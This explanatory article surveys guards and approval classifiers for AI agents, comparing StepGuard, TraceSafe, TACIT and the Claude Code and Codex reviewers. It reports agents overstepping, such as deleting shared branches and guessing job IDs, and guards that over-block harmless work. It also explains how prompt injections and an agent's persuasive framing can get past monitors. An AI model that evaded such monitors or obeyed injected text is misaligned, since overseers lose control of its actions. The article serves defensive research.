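These rows also match the four kinds of record in StepGuard's training data. A language model first writes a record in which the agent makes an unsafe choice at one planned step. It then keeps everything before that step and rewrites the rest twice, with the agent refusing in one version and working around the danger in the other:

safe version = steps before the unsafe action + rewritten steps

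The first three records share the same opening, including the hidden line, so a guard has to read what the agent did next to tell them apart. Because the fourth record uses the same tools in an ordinary task, the guard can't treat the email tool by itself as a warning sign.

Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 3,000 of these examples, then trained it on another 4,000 with reinforcement learning. An answer scores 0 if the verdict is wrong, 0.5 if only the verdict is right, and 1 if the risk type is right too. TS-Guard's reward, by contrast, includes credit for the other predictions even when the verdict on the action is wrong.

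After the first stage, the guard judged 91.1% of unsafe examples correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. The second stage therefore gave more weight to whichever class the guard was judging less accurately. This changed its accuracy to 86.4% on unsafe examples and 78.4% on safe ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning left a wider gap, with 88.3% and 75.3%.

### How well StepGuard keeps the two apart

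The researchers put several guards in front of the same agent, which was based on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AgentDyn, the second environment in the table, has longer tasks in which outside content often includes instructions that the agent should follow.

| Guard | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
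| None | 25.1% | 89.7% | 21.2% | 73.3% |
| TS-Guard | 6.2% | 92.8% | 13.8% | 70.0% |
| StepGuard | 1.2% | 90.7% | 9.3% | 66.7% |

Zheng and colleagues report that StepGuard cut successful attacks by 77.3% on average, with a 95% reduction on AgentDojo and a 56% reduction on AgentDyn. AgentDyn is probably closer to everyday use, where not every instruction in a document is an attack. On AgentHarm, StepGuard lowered the score for malicious behaviour from 22.8 to 3.4, but the share of harmless tasks the agent completed also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%.

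The checks on AgentDojo took about 0.6 seconds each and 2.5 seconds per task, or 7% of the total time.

A smaller test gives more direct evidence of whether the guard can separate a risk source from an unsafe action. The researchers read 100 records from an independent dataset and labelled each by what the agent did. Fifty were unsafe, and 25 of the 50 safe records contained an attack that the agent did not carry out. StepGuard correctly classified 88% of the unsafe records and 76% of the safe ones. TS-Guard's overall accuracy was 56%, though its developers designed it to judge single actions, not finished records.

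StepGuard still sometimes mistakes a suspicious input for an unsafe action. Of the 307 false positives examined from its main tests, 25.7% were cases where the agent had handled a suspicious input safely, and another 43.6% were legitimate uses of sensitive tools. Missed injections were less common, at 16.4% of the 268 false negatives.

### General guards on tool-use records

Most guards were trained to recognise harmful messages rather than harm in records full of tool calls. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 7 specialised guards and 13 general-purpose language models on more than 1,000 such records, and the general-purpose models consistently did better. A model's score correlated strongly (0.79) with how well it handled structured data such as JSON, a standard format for tool calls, but had almost no relation to its resistance to ordinary jailbreaks.

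The way the test was built helps explain the content guards' low scores. Chen and colleagues took records of agents completing harmless tasks and used code to insert one problem into each, at a known step. Only 5 of the 12 kinds of problem involve prompt injection or leaked private data. The other 7 are technical faults, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist or a tool description that contradicts the tool's name. Content guards weren't designed to catch these faults, so their low scores don't show that they would miss an injection.

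The benchmark includes injections in both tool descriptions and tool results, but when the injection is in a description, any call to that tool counts as a violation. StepGuard's labels would count the same call as safe if the agent had ignored the injected instruction. A guard that does well under one rule could do badly under the other, so developers need to check which rule a benchmark uses before comparing scores.

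Like StepGuard, *AgentDoG* marks a record unsafe only if at least one step is unsafe, so an agent that ignores an injection or refuses a malicious request gets the label "safe". The paper also labels the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the resulting harm separately, since "prompt injection" is a source of risk and "privacy harm" is a result.

*ATBench* (2026), the benchmark that *AgentDoG* uses, labels only finished records, not the single steps within them. A guard that scores well on it can find unsafe behaviour afterwards, which is useful for an audit but too late to stop an email from being sent. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), the newer version of the guard, also judges the entire record.

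A model that is good at auditing finished records isn't reliably good at checking actions in advance. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the 4-billion-parameter AgentDoG was 88.7% accurate on R-Judge, a set of finished records, but 53.7% accurate on proposed actions from AgentDojo. It strongly tended to answer "unsafe", and in one analysis it judged 98.8% of unsafe examples correctly but only 26.5% of safe ones.

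The content guards showed the opposite pattern on single actions. Qwen3Guard caught none of the unsafe AgentDojo actions in this test, while Llama Guard 3 beat StepGuard on AgentHarm, with 82.2% accuracy against 73.8%. StepGuard's training data contained few openly harmful requests. Adding 1,000 of them raised its AgentHarm accuracy by 8.3 points and barely changed its F1 score on AgentDojo, so a single guard can apparently learn both tasks.

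Training on agent records helps content guards too. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3Guard 4B caught 23.7% of unsafe records in ASSEBench, another benchmark of finished records. It caught 68.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 88.8% with *TRACE*, a method that gives the guard a compressed summary of a long record alongside the full text. This method is unrelated to the conversation guard of the same name tested on Crescendo.

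### What guards register but don't report

A guard may give the wrong verdict even when it has the evidence it needs. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, tested this with pairs of records from *TraceSafe*. The records in each pair had the same messages and final action, and differed only in the description of the called tool. One description lacked some information, which made the call unsafe. For example, a payment tool's description might no longer specify a currency, leaving the agent to guess.

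The researchers measured how often each of three guards gave the unsafe record in a pair the higher score. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5, and all three guards were at or below that. On other pairs, where one record contained openly harmful content, the same guards were above 0.7.

However, a simple direction in the activations of the guards' middle layers ranked up to 94% of the tool pairs correctly. When the researchers removed the same kind of information from a tool that the agent never called, the ranking fell to near chance, so the direction wasn't just detecting shortened descriptions. The directions for unsafe tool use and harmful content were nearly unrelated, which may be why training on harmful messages does so little to help guards detect unsafe tool calls.

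These pairs cover only missing information in tool descriptions, so the result may not extend to an agent that obeys a poisoned web page.

Jiao and Anderson used the finding to build TACIT, a classifier that reads activations instead of a written verdict. Unlike the probes in Anthropic's cascade, TACIT doesn't need the assistant's own activations. It uses those of a separate open model that reads the record, so it also works with agents based on closed models. The table gives the average macro-F1 on six benchmarks, first with TACIT trained on part of each benchmark and then with the tested benchmark left out of its training. The other guards received no further training.

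| Guard | TACIT trained on all six benchmarks | Tested benchmark left out of TACIT's training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 38.4 | 40.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| AgentDoG 4B | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| TACIT, one layer | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| TACIT, several layers | 86.2 | 65.7 |

TACIT's lead over AgentDoG shrinks from 24 points to fewer than 5 when the benchmark is new to TACIT. Much of the larger lead therefore comes from familiarity with each benchmark's records and labelling rules. A developer could still benefit from this familiarity by training such a classifier on records from the agent it will monitor.

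### What the tool results contribute

Mou et al. and Zheng et al. varied how they trained their guards but didn't compare versions with and without tool results, so their scores can't show how much tool results help.

In the alarm example, a guard might not need to read the web page. The user asked the agent to send a plan to the neighbour, and the agent is about to send an alarm code to someone else. The guard could detect the problem from the request and the action alone, but it couldn't tell whether an injection or the agent's own error caused it.

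The page matters more when the user asks the agent to follow its instructions. Suppose the request was "Register the alarm the way this page explains." Sending the neighbour's address to a company could then be what the user wanted, and a guard that can't read the page can't check whether the agent followed it. But if an attacker wrote the page, the attacker also chose where the details are sent, and a guard that reads the page could approve the action because it matches the instructions. The guard would need a source the attacker doesn't control, such as a list of recipients the user has approved, or it would have to ask the user before anything is sent.

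## Leaving out assistant text and tool results in coding agents

Asking the user to confirm an action protects them only if they read the request. Coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, can ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

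Most of those requests were probably harmless, but people approve dangerous ones too. In an experiment for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests, and 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than real users.

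Anthropic and OpenAI now each offer a classifier that approves a coding agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*), and OpenAI added Auto-review to its coding agent, Codex, a month later. Anthropic's classifier reads much less of the transcript than OpenAI's.

### Which actions the classifiers review

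Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit the project it is working on without a check, since the user can undo those edits. The classifier checks most other actions, including most shell commands and web requests.

Codex runs its agent in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and blocks network access by default. The reviewer runs only when the agent asks to do something outside those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

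In both products, the agent learns why its action was refused and can try something else. Claude Code normally goes back to asking the user after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Codex interrupts the agent after 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews.

### What each classifier reads

The target in both products is the agent's proposed next action. The next table compares the context each product uses, based on Anthropic's current documentation and OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

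| Part of the transcript | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| User messages | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's visible messages | No | Yes |
| The agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Earlier tool calls | Yes, except read-only lookups | The relevant ones |
| Tool results | No | The relevant ones |
| Other information | The project's instruction file and a few selected facts | Whatever the reviewer finds with its own read-only checks, which it rarely runs |

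Auto mode also removes the short description that the agent attaches to each tool call, leaving only the part that the computer will execute.

Claude Code can now have Anthropic's servers review actions as part of the session's normal model requests. Anthropic documents that Claude Code leaves tool results out of the classifier requests it sends itself, but this may not apply to the server's review. Codex still gives its reviewer tool results. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a November change that reserves part of the reviewer's input for selected results from code the agent has run.

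### Keeping the agent's arguments out

Anthropic's first reason for the narrow view is that the agent could talk the classifier into a bad decision. It might write that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier, or that the files it is about to delete are certainly its own. A classifier built on a language model may accept such a claim without checking it.

This can happen even when the agent isn't being deceptive. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for ordinary failures where the agent does more than the user wanted or misunderstands what its action will affect. In one case, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and it tried to delete branches on the shared server as well. An agent's explanation in that position would probably be sincere and sensible, and therefore more persuasive.

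OpenAI shares part of this concern. Trębacz and colleagues use a separate reviewer because the main agent's training rewards it for finishing the task, so it may treat an approval check as an obstacle. Charley Cunningham's *guardian initial feedback / tweaks*, a March 2026 change to the reviewer's code, gives the reviewer the sandbox's actual reason for blocking a command, instead of the agent's justification, when the agent retries it. But the reviewer can still read what the agent has told the user.

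Removing the agent's messages doesn't remove everything the agent wrote, because a tool call can contain a script or an email. Auto mode's classifier therefore has instructions to judge what an action would do, regardless of how the action looks. If the agent writes a script to a file and then runs the file, the classifier has to judge the script.

A classifier that reads only an agent's actions can also miss a harmful aim, because the agent's reasoning may reveal the aim while its actions still look ordinary. Anthropic regards monitoring the agent's reasoning as a separate safeguard for this case. The classifier covers the opposite case, where the agent conceals its reasoning but takes an action that breaks a rule.

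### Keeping hostile content out

The second reason is prompt injection, which is much harder against a classifier that never receives tool results.

Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs tool results. If a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", the classifier can block the action without seeing the file, because the user never asked the agent to send them.

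The argument is weaker when the user has asked the agent to follow a document, as in the request to register an alarm by following the instructions on a web page.

### When the origin of a value is missing

The main problem with leaving out tool results is that the classifier can't check where a value came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier needs the search results to distinguish an ID the agent found on the company's computing cluster from one it made up.

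In one case at Anthropic, an agent searched the cluster and picked the job with the most similar name, though the job could have belonged to someone else. Auto mode blocks this kind of guess. But it may also block the agent when the search has clearly identified the right job, because it doesn't read the search results.

The same limit affects other rules in auto mode. Some deletion commands use a variable to specify the target folder. If nothing the classifier reads gives the variable's value, it blocks the command because it can't tell which folder would be deleted. The agent can retry with the full path written out, so this usually takes one more attempt.

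Missing information can also make the classifier too lenient. It treats a code repository as private unless the repository's address or something else it receives suggests otherwise. If the agent runs a command that shows the repository is public, the classifier doesn't receive that output because it is a tool result. Anthropic notes that the classifier does take into account a user message saying the repository is public.

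Codex's reviewer has less of this problem because it can read the search that produced the job number, or look up the job's owner itself. But whatever it looks up may contain text written by strangers, which is the risk Anthropic wanted to avoid.

### Anthropic's test of three input views

Anthropic compared its chosen view with a wider one and a narrower one.

| What the classifier read | Result |
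|---|---|
| User messages and tool calls | The version Anthropic chose |
| The same, plus the agent's messages and tool results | Worse on the test set of overeager actions |
| Tool calls only | The fewest misses, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for |

The result in the last row arises because deleting a branch is generally dangerous, and only the user's message can show that it was the right thing to do. Without that message, a classifier has to treat every deletion as suspect, so it misses few dangerous ones but blocks a lot of legitimate work.

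The second row is more surprising, because the wider view contains everything in the chosen one. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less chance to influence the decision. If length is the problem, a short extract from each tool result might do no harm, but if the agent's framing is the problem, the classifier could safely read tool results without the agent's messages. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, because Anthropic describes adding the agent's messages and the tool results together.

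Anthropic published no figures for this comparison. Its published results use a set of 52 overeager actions. If the comparison used the same set, each action would account for almost 2 percentage points, and a few changed verdicts could produce a noticeable drop. The set contains only cases in which the agent went too far, so it can't be used to measure whether tool results help the classifier approve legitimate actions, which is where they seem most likely to be useful.

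The finding is consistent with the evidence that guards should read replies when the reply itself may be harmful. In a coding agent, the possible harm comes from the agent's actions, which the classifier reads in full, and the agent's messages are mostly commentary on those actions.

### Auto mode's error rates

Auto mode's classifier works in two stages, both of which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the published tests. The first stage answers only "yes" or "no" on whether to block the action, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it answers "yes", the second stage reads the same input and reasons about it before deciding. Only the final instruction differs, so the second stage can reuse most of the first stage's computation.

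| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears about 95% of the first stage's false alarms. It also clears about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage correctly flagged, so the miss rate rises from 6.6% to 17%.

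The 17% miss rate is the most realistic because it comes from actions Claude actually attempted. But it is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Tool results would probably not have prevented this mistake, because the classifier already had the user's words and inferred too much from them. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change made the classifier worse overall.

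If 1 in 1,000 reviewed actions were dangerous, only about one block in six would be correct, even with a false positive rate of 0.4%. But after a mistaken block, the agent usually needs just one more attempt.

### Why OpenAI's figures are not comparable

Trębacz and colleagues report these results for Auto-review, using GPT-5.4 Thinking as the reviewer.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests to leave the sandbox | 99.1% approved |
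| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% refused |
| Synthetic prompt injections that run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% refused |
| The same, plus destructive deletion and data tampering | 90.2% refused |

Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer allowed most of the missed injections in the last row because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed.

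OpenAI's 90.3% comes from synthetic cases, while the 83% recall of Anthropic's auto mode on overeager actions comes from real ones, so the difference doesn't show that reading more of the transcript helps. Danger may be more obvious in an invented case than in ordinary work. Auto mode's own recall was 94.3% on synthetic examples of data leaks.

The false positive rates also measure different things. OpenAI's 0.9% is the share of user-approved requests that Auto-review refused. Some of those refusals may have been correct, since users often approve requests without reading them. The 0.9% also covers only actions that the sandbox had stopped. Auto-review refused about 0.07% of all the agent's actions. Anthropic's 0.4% comes from a product that doesn't rely on a sandbox to filter actions first.

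The classifiers also used different models and followed different policies. Neither company has published results for its classifier on the other's test set.

The figures are also becoming dated. Auto mode's classifier now uses Claude Sonnet 5 by default. OpenAI announced in its July 2026 release notes that it would remove GPT-5.4 from Codex on 31 August for people who sign in with a ChatGPT account, which means many users probably have a newer reviewer too.

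### A separate scanner for tool results

The agent can read a poisoned web page that auto mode's classifier can't. If the page takes control of the agent, the classifier is the last check before the action, and it gets no warning of the attack. Anthropic therefore scans tool results with a separate probe before the agent reads them. When the probe finds something that looks like an attack, it leaves the text in place and adds a warning to the agent to be suspicious and return to the user's request.

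The probe reads hostile text but can't approve actions, so getting past it only removes a warning. The classifier that approves actions never reads that text. To succeed, an attack has to get past the probe, change what the agent does, and still produce an action that looks like something the user wanted. Anthropic expects this to be much harder than getting past either check alone, though it has not published how often the probe misses an attack.

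### When one agent gives work to another

A coding agent can hand part of a task to a second agent, called a subagent. In the subagent's transcript, the main agent's instructions take the place of the user's message, which is a problem for a classifier that relies on user messages.

Suppose a user asks why some tests are failing, and the main agent tells a subagent to delete the test database and rebuild it. In the subagent's transcript, that instruction appears as a user message, so the deletion looks like something the user requested. Only the main transcript shows that the main agent came up with it.

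Auto mode handles this by checking the work at three points:

1. Before the subagent starts, the classifier judges the task that the main agent wants to give it. The real user's messages are still in view at this point.
2. While the subagent works, its actions go through the same checks as the main agent's.
3. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews what it did and the report it wrote. An injection may have redirected a subagent whose original task was harmless.

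If the last check finds a problem, the main agent still receives the report, but with a security warning at the top. The classifier now also reviews messages that agents send each other while they work.

### Selected facts instead of raw results

Some decisions depend on facts that only a tool can supply. Anthropic has gradually added a few of these facts to the classifier's input without adding the tool results.

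The clearest example involves Git, the program most developers use to track changes to their code. Some Git commands permanently discard work that the user hasn't saved to the project's history, so a command that is harmless when everything is saved may otherwise destroy a day's work. Before the agent runs one of these commands, Claude Code itself checks the project for unsaved work and gives the classifier the result.

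This is safer than showing the classifier the agent's own tool results because Claude Code runs the check, so the agent can't choose what to report. The answer also has only a few possible values, so it can't contain a hidden instruction or an argument meant to sway the classifier. An attacker might still be able to make the fact false.

Anthropic announced a similar check in August 2026 for whether code is going to a public, private or trusted repository. The October documentation for Claude Code's own classifier requests still warns that the output of a visibility check doesn't reach the classifier, so the classifier may not have this information in every session.

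Users and administrators can list their company's trusted repositories, storage and web domains, so that the classifier doesn't have to infer from tool results whether a destination is safe. Claude Code accepts this list from the user's or organisation's settings but not from settings stored in the project, because someone could publish a project that lists their own servers as trusted.

The classifier does read CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for the agent that often sits in the project. This lets a team write a rule such as "never force push" once and have it apply to both the agent and the classifier. But the classifier's input then includes more than what the user typed, and the file is only as trustworthy as the people who can edit it.

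Developers can also write a small program that adds a note to a tool result for the classifier to read. A note such as "this job belongs to the current user" would solve the problem with job abc123. A program that copied the whole result into the note would bring back the risk of injection.

Some evidence suggests that these additions help. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks before and after Anthropic improved it, mainly by adding information about repository visibility and the state of the project's files, and new rules on handling data. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic added the information and the rules together, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed.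 Anthropic also didn't report whether the new version blocked more harmless actions.

### The August 2026 injection test

Trajectory Labs, a company commissioned by Anthropic, ran the only published test of both products on the same attacks. It prepared 72 situations in which an agent encounters a prompt injection and ran each one ten times. Anthropic did not have access to them beforehand. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm to a real user, such as financial fraud or the theft of private data.

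| Agent | Attacks that succeeded with no approval checks | Attacks that succeeded with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Auto mode's apparent advantage in the last column comes mostly from the Claude models, so it is little evidence for a narrow input view. Claude resisted nearly all of these attacks without auto mode, so the classifier could have lowered the success rate by at most 0.09 percentage points. Auto-review cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about 69%, but it had far more attacks to stop, so this doesn't show that it is the better classifier.

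The products differ in other ways that affect the result. Auto mode includes the scanner for tool results, and the published figures don't separate its effect from the classifier's. Auto-review judges only actions that need approval, so some successful attacks may never have reached the reviewer. Trajectory Labs also gave both agents its own browser tools, so the test didn't include the safeguards in each company's browser extension.

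Even the zero success rate is less precise than it looks, because ten runs of the same situation are not ten independent tests, and 72 situations are too few to rule out a success rate of a few per cent on attacks of a different kind.

Another reason for caution is that Anthropic paid for the test and published the results in an announcement promoting auto mode. The attacks don't obviously favour Claude, since their developers had optimised them against an older Claude model. Anthropic also acknowledges that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review a week before the announcement, which could change the results.

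A test of how the classifier's input affects its performance would have to use the same agent and classifier model in every run and change only that input. Outside researchers could do this with Codex, because OpenAI has published the reviewer's code. They could remove the tool results, then the agent's messages, and count how many attacks get through and how many legitimate actions the reviewer refuses.
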